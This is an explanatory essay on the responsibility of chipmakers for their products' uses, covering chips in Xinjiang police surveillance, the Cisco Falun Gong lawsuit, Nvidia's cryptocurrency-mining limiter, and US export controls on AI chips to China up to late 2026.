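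Procurement documents contained the information that could have distinguished the two. IPVM's *China Uyghur Analytic Projects Require Intel And NVIDIA, Intel Condemns, NVIDIA Silent* describes such documents for at least eight Chinese police projects, which required Intel and NVIDIA chips to run software for detecting Uyghurs. Radio Free Asia (2021) reported on a Chinese company whose system let police tag people as Uyghur, Tibetan or Han Chinese, and whose face-capture equipment used an Intel processor. A sales department that read such a tender would learn the intended use, which the chip could not detect. By Miller's test, from the first section, the V100 does not embody the value of surveillance, because every feature has another good justification. A laptop feature that sorts people by race comes much closer to embodying that value.

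### Military buyers

Armed forces also buy chips designed for civilian customers. In *Silicon Twist* (2022), Ryan Fedasiuk, Karson Elmgren and Ellen Lu of Georgetown University examined 24 contracts that Chinese military units and state defence companies awarded in 2020. They found 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by Nvidia, Intel and two other American companies, and no orders for high-end AI chips designed in China. In January 2024, Reuters reported on more than 100 tenders in which Chinese state bodies had obtained Nvidia's A100 after the United States restricted it. A military unit in Wuxi sought three A100s.

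These numbers are tiny next to the million chips in a large data centre. Published contracts probably leave out the most sensitive purchases, so they are a poor guide to the total, but they show that military units could buy such chips from local intermediaries without dealing with Nvidia. American forces buy the same products openly. In 2020 the US Defense Department announced a Navy supercomputer with 112 V100s, the model used in Urumqi. A chipmaker that objected to every military use still could not design a V100 that worked for civilian weather forecasters but not for navies, which also forecast the weather.

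### The case that the makers share responsibility

The chip worked the same way for every use, so any responsibility Intel and Nvidia bear must come from what they did when they sold it. The argument that they share some of the blame with the authorities, who bear most of it, has four premises.

1. Their chips contributed to the surveillance.
2. They knew, or should have known, how the customer would use the chips.
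3. They could have acted differently at a reasonable cost.
4. A company that knowingly contributes to serious harm that it could reasonably have avoided shares responsibility for it.

The usual objection to the claim about contribution is that a processor is a general-purpose product, and nobody blames a power company for the electricity that a prison uses. One reason to see chips differently comes from the engineer Jack Poulson, founder of the advocacy group Tech Inquiry. He told Mozur and Clark that a surveillance state is limited mainly by its ability to pick out the events that matter, and that large-scale AI removes that limit. Another reason is that a contribution matters more when the buyer can't easily replace it. Xinjiang could have bought electricity from almost anyone, but China in 2020 lacked viable home-made alternatives to Western chips and storage, according to Millward and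 Peterson (2020). This reply works well for the V100s, but not for the cheaper Intel chips in the systems that police in two Xinjiang counties bought in 2019, because similar chips run ordinary office servers worldwide.

The companies' defence is that they did not know how their chips would be used because the chips were resold. Once Intel had sold a processor to Sugon, it had little control over where it went, and Sugon had many harmless customers. This is a good defence for an ordinary server, but a much weaker one for one of the world's fastest supercomputers, because there are few such machines. SpyTalk also argues that the two companies were closer to the end use than they admitted. State media and Sugon had publicised the centre's links with the police since 2015.

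How much the companies should have known depends on when they sold the chips. Sugon began developing the centre before reports of mass detention were widespread, so people at Nvidia could reasonably have seen the first order as a city project, though police video surveillance in a region with a history of ethnic repression should have prompted some questions. By July 2018, Axios was warning American companies about this use in *How U.S. tech powers China's surveillance state* (2018). The V100s were running by November 2019, when governments were already protesting about Xinjiang. Neither company has disclosed when it sold the chips for that upgrade.

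Intel and Nvidia could each have refused to sell, but a rival might have made the sale anyway. AMD competes with both, and in 2016 it had licensed processor designs to a Chinese venture with ties to Sugon. American companies as a group had no such rival, so a government ban can stop sales that one company's refusal cannot. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch said that China's dependence on American chips had helped the world push back, but she feared that China would have its own chips within a few years.

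Even where the objection is true, it may not excuse anyone. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar case, in which George, a chemist who needs work, is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George knows that if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Williams thought that any moral theory that looks only at outcomes leaves out something important, because it matters to George that he would be the one doing the work. People who judge acts by their consequences can reply that refusing would only make George feel better. But that reply depends on being nearly certain that someone else would take his place, and sellers have an interest in believing that someone would.

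Nvidia could have changed how it handled the sale without leaving China. It could have dropped the centre from its marketing, asked Sugon what the order was for, or declined that one project, at a small cost to a company of its size. Other companies have restricted their sales in similar ways. IBM says it has prohibited sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015, and Thermo Fisher, which makes DNA kits, stopped selling in Xinjiang in 2021. Open criticism can do a company more harm. In December 2021 Intel told its suppliers to avoid labour and goods from Xinjiang, then apologised after an outcry in China.

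Acting early is important because a sale is hard to undo. Nvidia said it had given Sugon no technical help since the 2019 restrictions, but installed chips keep working without that help. IBM cut its ties with Landasoft in 2014, but Landasoft then built its own platform from a copy of IBM's software.

The case against the makers is therefore strongest for the later V100s and weakest for cheap processors and the first chips in 2016. It is stronger against Nvidia than Intel, because Nvidia advertised the centre and later worked with other surveillance firms. As far as the evidence shows, neither company built anything solely for the Urumqi centre.

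### Cisco and the Golden Shield

In 2011, members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999, sued the American company Cisco and two of its executives over its work on the Golden Shield, a police surveillance system. According to their complaint, Cisco promised in its marketing in China to tailor the system to the campaign against Falun Gong, and its engineers in California then built features that identified believers from their internet use. The plaintiffs say that Chinese officials used the information while torturing them or their relatives to make them give up their faith.

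Cisco disputes the allegations, and no court has tried them, but the Associated Press reviewed a 2008 Cisco presentation claiming that the company's products could identify over 90% of Falun Gong material on the web. If the complaint is accurate, Cisco designed a feature for the police to find members of one religion. The usual objections that a product is general-purpose, that resale is to blame, or that designers can't know how it will be used would then have little force. The remaining objection is that a rival would have done it, but according to the complaint, China turned to American companies because its own engineers lacked the expertise.

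The case moved between courts for 15 years. According to Bloomberg (2023), a district judge found it plausible in 2014 that Cisco had customised software used to track believers, but dismissed the suit because the abuses took place abroad. An appeals court revived it in 2023. According to *Current Cases* by the Human Rights Law Foundation, a group on the plaintiffs' side, the court distinguished exporting network technology from designing and selling tools in a way that assists grave abuses, and held that a company aids a crime if it knowingly gives help that has a substantial effect on the crime.

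That distinction might have settled when ordinary trade becomes complicity. Cisco told the Associated Press that the suit threatened companies "merely for legal exports of off-the-shelf goods and services", while the plaintiffs' case rested on the claim that these goods were not off the shelf. But on 23 June 2026 the Supreme Court ended the case on other grounds. Justice Amy Coney Barrett (2026), in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*, wrote for six of the nine justices that courts may not create new kinds of claim under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in American courts over violations of international law. Her main reasons were that such suits interfere with foreign policy and that only Congress should decide whom people can sue.

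The Court left in place its earlier assumption that people may sue over three offences known in the eighteenth century: piracy, violating a safe conduct (a promise of protected passage), and infringing the rights of ambassadors. The other law in the case, the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, allows suits against anyone who "subjects" a person to torture. Eight justices agreed that this does not cover people who only help the torturer. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented on both points, and two other justices joined her on the 1789 law. She noted that Cisco had not disputed that international law recognises liability for aiding such abuses, and that Congress and several administrations had already condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong. That makes the worry about foreign policy hard to accept in this case. Barrett replied that judges should not decide which lawsuits suit American foreign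 policy, but this argument is stronger as a general point about courts than when applied to Cisco.

The justices did not decide whether Cisco did what the plaintiffs say, or whether doing so would have been wrong. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which had filed a brief supporting Cisco, praised the Court for staying within its powers. In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, a writer who had joined a brief on the other side objected that no court will now examine the claims under federal law. In July, CACI (2026), an American military contractor, cited the ruling when it asked an appeals court to throw out a jury's verdict over the abuse of detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* (2026), the Court has "largely closed that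 door", though Congress could reopen it by passing a law.

### Three levels of involvement

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, still give companies a standard, although no court enforces it directly. Under the principles, companies should look for the harm their business may do to people and respond according to how they are involved.

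| Involvement | Example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | Its own guards beat detainees | Stop, and help to remedy the harm |
| It contributes to the harm | It designs a tool for finding members of a persecuted religion | Stop its part, help with a remedy, and press others to reduce the remaining harm |
| Its products are directly linked to the harm through a business partner | Its customer builds a police system from its ordinary chips | Press the customer to change, and consider ending the relationship; it need not provide a remedy itself |

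If the allegations are true, Cisco contributed to the harm. Intel and Nvidia seem to have been directly linked to it at first, through Sugon, which would have required them to use their influence over Sugon but not to compensate anyone in Xinjiang. But in 2017 the UN human rights office advised, in response to a question about banks, that a company that knows a client is involved in a continuing harm and takes no reasonable steps in response may eventually be contributing to it. On that view, each year of sales after the warnings of 2018 would have brought Intel and Nvidia closer to owing a remedy.

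Placing them more exactly would require Sugon's orders, the dates of the sales, and the messages between its staff and the chipmakers' engineers. Plaintiffs in an American lawsuit can demand such documents once a judge allows the case to proceed. The people under camera surveillance in Urumqi had no say in the sales, and after the Cisco ruling they have very little chance of getting a federal court to order the companies to produce the records.

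## Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining in gaming cards

In February 2021, three months after the *New York Times* report on Urumqi, Nvidia announced that its GeForce RTX 3060, a graphics card made for video games, would mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum at about half speed. Nvidia said it had not foreseen any misuse in Urumqi, but this time it expected a lawful use that it did not want, and it built a restriction into the card.

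### Why miners bought gaming cards

Ethereum then depended on computers that competed to find a number that gave an acceptable result when put through a fixed formula. About every 13 seconds, one succeeded and earned new coins. Each attempt is called a hash, and a card's hash rate is the number of attempts it makes per second. GPUs were good at this, so miners bought them in bulk during a worldwide chip shortage.

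Gamers had to compete with people who bought cards as an investment. In March 2021 an unrestricted RTX 3060 could earn about $5 a day in profit, so at its list price of $329 it would pay for itself in 66 days. Wilson (2022), in *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns*, tracked four of Nvidia's other cards on the resale site StockX from June to September 2021 and found that they sold on average for 154 to 257% of their launch prices. The RTX 3060 Ti, launched at $399, sold for about $1,027. When Ethereum rose by 1% in a day, the price of the RTX 3080 tended to rise by 0.22% and that of the RTX 3060 Ti by 0.19%. The other two cards, which gave less mining speed for the money, showed no clear link. This suggests that miners helped set the prices of the cards that suited them best, although Ethereum explained only about 8% of the daily changes in the RTX 3080's price.

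Wuebbling (2021), in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, explained on Nvidia's behalf that the limit would help gamers get cards. He also introduced the Cryptocurrency Mining Processor (CMP), a separate line for miners that had no display outputs and so could not be used for games. He wrote that CMP chips did not meet the GeForce specifications, so selling them would not take cards away from gamers.

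### How the limit worked

The limit needed three parts of the card's system to work together.

1. The driver, the software through which a computer controls the card, looked for particular features of Ethereum's mining formula and slowed the card when it found them.
2. The card's firmware accepted only drivers with Nvidia's digital signature, a code that shows who issued a file and that nobody has altered it.
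3. The chip took part in these checks too. An Nvidia spokesman, Bryan Del Rizzo, described a "secure handshake" between driver, chip and firmware, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*.

Ethereum mining was easy to detect because, unlike games and most other programs, it consisted almost entirely of fetching data from random places in memory. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*, had not seen the limit slow anything besides Ethereum mining on the RTX 3060.

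### How it failed

Nvidia itself lifted the limit on the first RTX 3060 cards within three weeks of their launch. It released a test driver for developers that lacked part of the limiting code, and two German websites found that the card then mined at full speed. Nvidia said it had included internal code by accident, and withdrew the driver. But the cards still accepted the driver because it carried Nvidia's genuine signature, and it had no expiry date. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) pointed out that people could go on sharing copies indefinitely. The driver did less damage than it might have because it ran on Windows, while most industrial miners preferred Linux.

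In May 2021 Nvidia extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, with firmware that did not work with older drivers. Wuebbling promised in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that the boxes would carry a "Lite Hash Rate" label and that cards people already owned would not change. Nvidia did not limit the RTX 3090, which at $1,500 was less popular with miners.

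In early 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen a terabyte of Nvidia's data and demanded that the company remove the limit. It later demanded that Nvidia publish the code of all its drivers, and threatened to release the company's chip designs if it refused, according to Computing's *Hackers warn Nvidia to open-source their GPU drivers or face data leak*. Bloomberg Law's *Teenagers Convicted of Uber and Nvidia Lapsus$ UK Hacks* (2023) reports that a London jury later found that two teenagers had committed offences against companies including Nvidia. Psychiatrists had judged the older one, aged 18, unfit to stand trial, so in his case the jury decided only whether he had done the acts, according to The Star's *Jury says UK teens were part of the hacking group* (2023).

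On 7 May 2022 NiceHash, which makes mining software, said it could fully remove the limit on some cards. Several outlets tested the software and confirmed the claim, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance*. That September, Ethereum replaced mining with a system in which people deposit coins for the right to confirm transactions. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum's Merge Completed Without a Hitch, GPUs Are Free* estimated that about 20 million GPUs had been mining until then.

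### Did gamers get more cards, or cheaper ones?

There is no good evidence that the limit got more cards to gamers. Nvidia did not publish how many cards went to gamers, and it told investors it had limited visibility into how much mining affected demand for its GPUs, according to CoinDesk (2022).

Prices are the next best evidence. AMD's Radeon cards offer a rough comparison because AMD said in 2021 that it would not limit mining on them. The figures below show how far German shop prices were above the recommended price. The website 3DCenter collected them, and HWCooling reported them in *GPUs finally getting cheaper, Radeon prices are lowest in a year*.

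| Date | GeForce (Nvidia) | Radeon (AMD) |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Over 200% | Over 100% |
| Early July 2021 | 55–57% | 55–57% |
| December 2021 | 87% | 83% |
| Mid-February 2022 | 57% | 45% |

GeForce prices fell much further between May and July, just as the new limited cards reached the shops. But HWCooling suspects that miners had rushed to buy unlimited cards before then, in which case the limit had helped to cause the peak. Mining also became far less profitable in June, after a crackdown in China. The second half of the year is a better test of the limit, because cryptocurrency prices recovered and most new GeForce cards carried it. GeForce and Radeon prices rose by about the same amount, whereas GeForce prices should have risen less if the limit had put miners off. This is not conclusive, since miners who switched to Radeon would have pushed some gamers towards GeForce, evening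 out the prices.

The RTX 3090, which never had the limit, gives another comparison. Figures from Hashrate Index, a mining-industry website, imply that the prices of the RTX 3070 and 3080 fell by about 25% over June and July 2021, while the RTX 3090's fell by about 19%. The limit may have caused the larger fall, but fewer of the RTX 3090's buyers were miners, so a slump in mining should have lowered its price less anyway. Over the year to August 2022, the prices of all three cards fell by 60 or 61%.

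Miners played down the limit. PC Gamer's *Miners say Nvidia's cryptocurrency limiter hasn't deterred them from buying GPUs* describes one who owned nearly 30 limited RTX 3060 cards. Sales of Nvidia's own mining cards also suggest that the limit did little, because they fell from $266 million a quarter in mid-2021 to $105 million and then $24 million while mining was still profitable. Card prices seem to have followed the price of Ethereum, and any effect of the limit was too small to distinguish.

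### Was Nvidia entitled to do it?

The fairness argument is that miners base their bids on what a card will earn, and a student saving up for one can't match them, however much she wants it. Shops often ration scarce goods, for example by selling one to each customer, and few people object. But playing games has no obvious moral priority over mining. Mining's heavy electricity use would have been a reason to discourage it, but Nvidia did not give that reason and was selling miners other cards. Some people also used one card for both gaming and mining, as readers of the security company Sophos pointed out in complaints.

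TweakTown's article argued that owners should be able to do whatever they like with a card at full speed. Nobody has a right to a faster card than the one advertised, and Nvidia announced the limit before the RTX 3060 went on sale, though few if any boxes mentioned it, so some buyers may not have known. The owner's freedom to modify the card is harder to dismiss, because the signature checks let Nvidia keep deciding which drivers a card would accept long after the sale. Nvidia used that power narrowly and spared existing owners, but they had only its word that it would continue to do so.

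Nvidia had a clear commercial interest in the limit. Smith notes that its mining cards fetched higher prices, and that when the boom ended they would not compete with new GeForce cards on the second-hand market, as used cards had in 2018. The limit also made the mining cards look more efficient by comparison. In February 2021, AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* listed the fastest of them at 0.27 million hashes per second per watt, against 0.44 for an RTX 3080. At half speed and the same power, the RTX 3080 would drop to 0.22.

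A profit motive does not make a policy unfair. In 1996 the economists Raymond Deneckere and Preston McAfee described manufacturers that deliberately worsened a product to sell it to a separate group of customers. IBM, for instance, added delays to its normal laser printer so that it printed half as fast, and sold the slower version for less. They showed that this can leave every customer better off, because some people get a product they could not otherwise afford. That defence would work for Nvidia if the limit had lowered prices for gamers, but nobody has shown that it did. The plan also had a drawback for gamers that Nvidia did not mention. In September 2022 graphics cards in China fell to their lowest prices, according to Cao in *Ethereum Merge pushes GPU prices in China to ‘lowest level’*, and miners had millions of used cards to sell. If all the miners had bought cards without display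 outputs, gamers would have missed those bargains.

### The data-centre licence of 2017

Nvidia had tried a different kind of restriction in late 2017, when it changed the licence for its GeForce drivers to forbid their use in data centres. This mainly affected companies that wanted to run AI on cheap gaming cards. A GeForce GTX 1080 Ti cost $699, while the V100, the accelerator later used in Urumqi, cost roughly ten times as much or more. Nvidia said it had not designed GeForce cards to run around the clock in crowded racks and did not mean to stop small-scale research. The licence's only exception was for cryptocurrency mining. Mining cards in a warehouse also run hot around the clock, so the exception makes it hard to believe that overheating was the main concern.

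The restriction applied to the driver because Nvidia licenses its drivers but sells its cards, and American law gives a seller less control over goods after a sale. Earlier in 2017 the Supreme Court had ruled that the printer company Lexmark could not use its patents to stop others from refilling and reselling cartridges it had sold, although a contract might still bind the first buyer.

The licence change did not slow GeForce cards running AI programs in data centres, so enforcement depended on Nvidia discovering violations and being willing to sue or refuse further sales. That threatens a cloud company that advertises its servers and needs Nvidia's next product, but hardly threatens a company that keeps quiet. A licence is better than a technical limit at allowing for circumstances. Nvidia could decide to ignore a university's small cluster, whereas the mining limit slowed a student's single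 card as much as each card in a warehouse.

### What carries over to AI chips

The accident of March 2021 is the part of this case that applies most widely to other chips. Any lock that depends on signatures also depends on the people who sign, and one wrong release can undo it. A maker can reduce that risk by keeping the ability to cancel old software, as Nvidia did with its later firmware, but this also gives the maker lasting power over chips that other people own. That power matters much more when the owner is a hospital or a foreign government than when it is a gamer.

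Forbidden AI computation would be far harder for a chip to recognise than Ethereum mining. Every Ethereum miner had to run the same formula, because the network rejected any other answer. AI developers can change their models, number formats and training methods, and the purpose of a computation cannot be identified from its arithmetic, as with the V100s in Urumqi. A limit on the amount of computing, or on how fast chips exchange data, is easier to build because the chip only has to measure a quantity, but it would also slow large scientific simulations unrelated to AI. Mistakes would also do more harm, since a false alarm on a gaming card inconveniences one user, while one in a data centre could interrupt a service that many people rely on.

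A limit on AI chips would also face stronger attackers. Teenagers broke into Nvidia, and a mining-software company defeated the mining limit, for a few dollars per card per day. AI chips are worth far more than gaming cards, and a government that wanted them for its army could pay engineers to spend years taking one apart. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Hacked* (2022) treated the theft of Nvidia's files as a matter of national security. A limit that a state required, or that several states agreed on, would have to withstand attackers like these for as long as the chips were useful, whereas the mining limit held, at least in part, for about a year on most new gaming cards.

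Large owners of AI chips have more to lose than miners did. Someone with one gaming card could install the NiceHash software in a few minutes at almost no risk. A cloud company that disabled a limit on a hundred thousand accelerators would need many employees to keep the secret, and could lose its supply of new chips if one of them talked.

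## Chips and export rules: the H800, the H20 and the H200

Nvidia chose to slow its gaming cards, but the US government decides how fast a data-centre chip it may sell to China without a licence. Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips just under that limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that licenses exports, sets the rules. When it first restricted AI chips in October 2022, it said they could contribute to weapons of mass destruction, military modernisation and human rights abuses (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). To act on those concerns, it had to set numerical limits that exporters could check their chips against.

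### The formula

The main number is now total processing performance, or TPP:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is how many trillions of multiply-and-add steps the chip can do per second at its peak. The formula has a 2 because each step is two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Nvidia's published speeds already include both, so anyone can find a chip's TPP by multiplying its published speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length of the numbers in bits.

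Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 gives 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but this assumes that half the numbers are zeros, which the chip can skip. The rule doesn't count this speedup, so the figure falls to about 990 trillion. The TPP is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. The H100 does twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which are half as long, so its TPP is the same. If the rule didn't multiply by length, a maker could make a chip look slow by quoting its speed on long numbers.

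The 2022 rule used the same product but did not call it TPP. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a chip needed a licence for China if it scored 4,800 or more and its links to other chips carried 600 billion bytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, then its most widely used AI chip, scored 4,992 and had links of exactly 600 billion bytes per second, so BIS evidently set both thresholds to cover it.

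The rule covered only chips that exceeded both thresholds, so Nvidia needed to change only one feature. Within weeks it was selling the A800, an A100 with links of 400 billion bytes per second. In 2023 it made the same change to the H100 and called the result the H800. The H800's TPP was still about 15,800, more than three times the threshold, but it was legal to export. The slow links would pass Miller's test for whether an object embodies a value, since no customer wanted them and their only purpose was to meet the export rule.

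BIS closed this gap in October 2023. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) dropped the test of links between chips and added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The density test was meant to stop buyers from combining many small, efficient chips to match a large one.

| Rule | Which data-centre chips it covers |
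|---|---|
| October 2022 | Score of 4,800 or more, and links of 600 billion bytes per second or more |
| October 2023, upper tier | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density of 5.92 or more |
| October 2023, lower tier | TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with density from 1.6 up to 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density from 3.2 up to 5.92 |

Nvidia responded with the H20, which performs 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, about 1.3% below 2,400. The chip measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold in the other lower-tier test. A chip with the same speed but an area under 740 square millimetres would have needed a licence. Nvidia therefore complied by slowing down a full-sized chip, which wastes silicon.

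Numerical limits like these can also cover products that regulators did not mean to restrict. For *A Growing Yard*, researchers at Georgetown University's CSET checked more than 900 chips against the 2023 criteria. They concluded that an ordinary CPU would need a licence if it became fast enough, and they doubt that BIS intended this.

### What Nvidia cut and what it kept

| Chip | Speed on 16-bit numbers (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Links to other chips (billion bytes per second) | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory speed (trillion bytes per second) |
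|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 990 | 15,800 | 900 | 80 | 3.35 |
| H800 | 990 | 15,800 | 400 | 80 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,370 | 900 | 96 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 990 | 15,800 | 900 | 141 | 4.8 |

The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed, but it has more memory, and the memory is faster. Neither the 2022 nor the 2023 threshold measured memory, although memory speed limits how fast a chip can write an answer for one user. For Llama 3 8B, whose weights fill 16 billion bytes, the H20's limit is

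$$\frac{4.0 \times 10^{12}}{16 \times 10^{9}} = 250 \text{ tokens per second}$$

against about 210 for the H100. For this job the chip that met the export rule is slightly better than the one the rule banned. It is up to 6.7 times slower at reading long prompts and at training, where arithmetic is the limit. The H20 was therefore a poor chip for developing a large model and a good one for running it, and running models is what a chatbot company with millions of users mostly does.

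In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if companies redesigned a chip around a particular threshold so that it could still do AI, she would restrict its export the next day. Nvidia argues that companies may sell what a published threshold allows, and that they cannot plan products around a regulator's unstated wishes. That is legally correct, but Nvidia's engineers knew better than BIS which features mattered for AI, so a rule with a few fixed numbers gave them an advantage each time.

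### How DeepSeek worked around the slower links

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published the most detailed account of building a large model on these chips. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training the V3 model on 2,048 H800s. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means most of its 671 billion weights belong to separate blocks called experts. For each token, the model picks eight of the 256 experts in a layer, so it uses only about 37 billion weights.

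This saves arithmetic but creates traffic, because each token's data has to travel to the experts it needs, which sit on different GPUs. Each server holds eight GPUs. By DeepSeek's figures, the links inside a server delivered about 160 billion bytes per second to each GPU, and the network between servers delivered about 50 billion. The engineers reduced the resulting delays in several steps.

1. They divided the experts into groups and allowed each token to use experts on at most four servers.
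2. Data went over the slower network once per server. The GPU that received it then passed it over the faster internal links to the GPUs that held the experts.
3. They scheduled the work so that a GPU calculated on one batch of data while another batch was in transit, which hid most of the waiting.
4. They reserved 20 of each H800's 132 processing cores for managing the traffic. They wrote that this limited the chip's computing speed and asked hardware makers to build dedicated circuits for the job.

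DeepSeek also did much of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. The final training run took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, or less than two months on 2,048 chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a 2025 paper by the company's engineers, describes the reduced speed of the H800's links as a challenge for demanding work.

The episode is good evidence that the 2022 threshold was badly chosen. Skilled engineers can work around slow links in software, and the H800 matched the H100's speed on the low-precision arithmetic that AI models use. But the figures suggest that the cut in link speed mattered less than people often assume. The hardest bottleneck was the network between servers, which the rule did not cover and which also limits H100 users. DeepSeek calculated that its method could have sent each token to as many as 13 experts without extra delay, and V3 used eight. The engineers may have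 chosen eight partly because of the slower links, but nobody has tested this by training the same model on H100s.

V3 is weak evidence that export controls in general do not work. Selling H800s to China was legal until October 2023, so DeepSeek could train on powerful chips that the controls did not block. V3's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million covers only the final run, at an assumed rental price, and not earlier experiments. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips, and he had little reason to exaggerate the effect of American policy. There is also some doubt about which chips DeepSeek used later. A letter to the commerce secretary by Moolenaar (2025), the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, cites a press report that the company had used banned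 Nvidia chips.

### The H20 ban, its reversal and the government's share

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. The order also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory speed or link speed, the two features Nvidia had kept. Nvidia had to write off $4.5 billion in unsold chips and purchase commitments.

Three months later the administration changed its mind. Nvidia said in July that officials had assured it that they would grant licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that selling Chinese developers chips a few steps behind the best would keep them dependent on American technology, and linked the decision to talks about China's exports of rare-earth magnets. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the H20 and from AMD's equivalent, the MI308.

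According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, some former officials objected to trading national security decisions for revenue or trade concessions, partly because earlier administrations had refused China's attempts to bargain over controls. The payment also faces a legal objection, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. More basically, a payment does not make a chip less dangerous. If the H20 would help the Chinese army, 15% of the revenue does not make up for that, and if it would not, the government had no security reason to hold up the sale. The payment also gives the government a financial interest in approving more licences.

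The revenue share raised very little money because China's government then discouraged purchases. On 31 July its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied. Officials urged companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work. In September, the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. In November, Reuters reported that state-funded data centres had to use Chinese AI chips. Beijing was protecting its own chipmakers' market, and it may also have distrusted a supplier that Washington had just shown it could cut off at a day's notice.

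### Licences for the H200

On 8 December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China and that the US government would take a 25% share. The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20 and faster memory. Moolenaar objected that China could receive millions of chips "generations beyond its domestic capabilities".

BIS wrote the decision into a rule in January 2026. Chips above the 2023 thresholds still needed a licence, but BIS would now review applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 scores about 15,800 and 4,800 on those measures, and AMD's MI325X about 20,900 and 6,000. BIS seems to have set these limits to fit chips already on sale, whereas in 2023 Nvidia had designed a chip to fit the government's limits.

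Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) describes the conditions. An applicant had to show that the exports would not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, that the buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips. The testing also made the government's share easier to collect. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States for testing before going on to China, and the administration put a 25% tariff on such imports.

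Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, defended the policy to Congress by calling the H200 "suboptimal" and saying that Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained off limits. The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) reports that he also said total exports could not exceed 50% of the volume sold to American customers. The H200 is suboptimal compared with Blackwell, but its TPP is more than three times the threshold for the upper tier in the 2023 rule.

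The public learned the scale of the licences on 19 November 2026. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS had approved more than 879,000, or about 26%. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) gives the exact figure as 879,868, for applications between December 2025 and May 2026.

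The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists the approvals for four Chinese companies that the Pentagon has named as backed by the military: 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These approvals make up 31% of the total. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called that share astonishing and doubted that the Commerce Department had done a serious security review. The department replied that its rule had added significant security requirements.

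Approved chips were not always delivered. The entries that Mathur describes, including large orders for ByteDance and the taxi company Didi, are marked "not shipped". According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026), no H200s had arrived by May, and in July a Commerce official told the committee that shipments had started but were very few. Chinese restrictions were part of the reason. In January, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officers had been told to refuse H200s, and later that the government had let a few large companies buy a limited number. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

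Mast, who released the figures, sponsors a bill to restrict these sales, so he had a reason to publish the approvals when he did. The claim in his statement that Nvidia asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" is an allegation, not a finding. The licence figures are more reliable, because the Commerce Department defended its decisions without disputing the numbers. If every approved chip had been delivered, they would have drawn 0.6 to 0.9 gigawatts, a small fraction of the five gigawatts that Broadcom expects Anthropic to add in 2027. They would have mattered much more to China, where such chips are scarce.

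### Renting chips across the border

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can rent one in another country. For years the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because nobody ships the customer anything. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice and explains how BIS departed from it in a rule released on 15 November 2026 that took effect four days later. BIS said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, an unusual statement that WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

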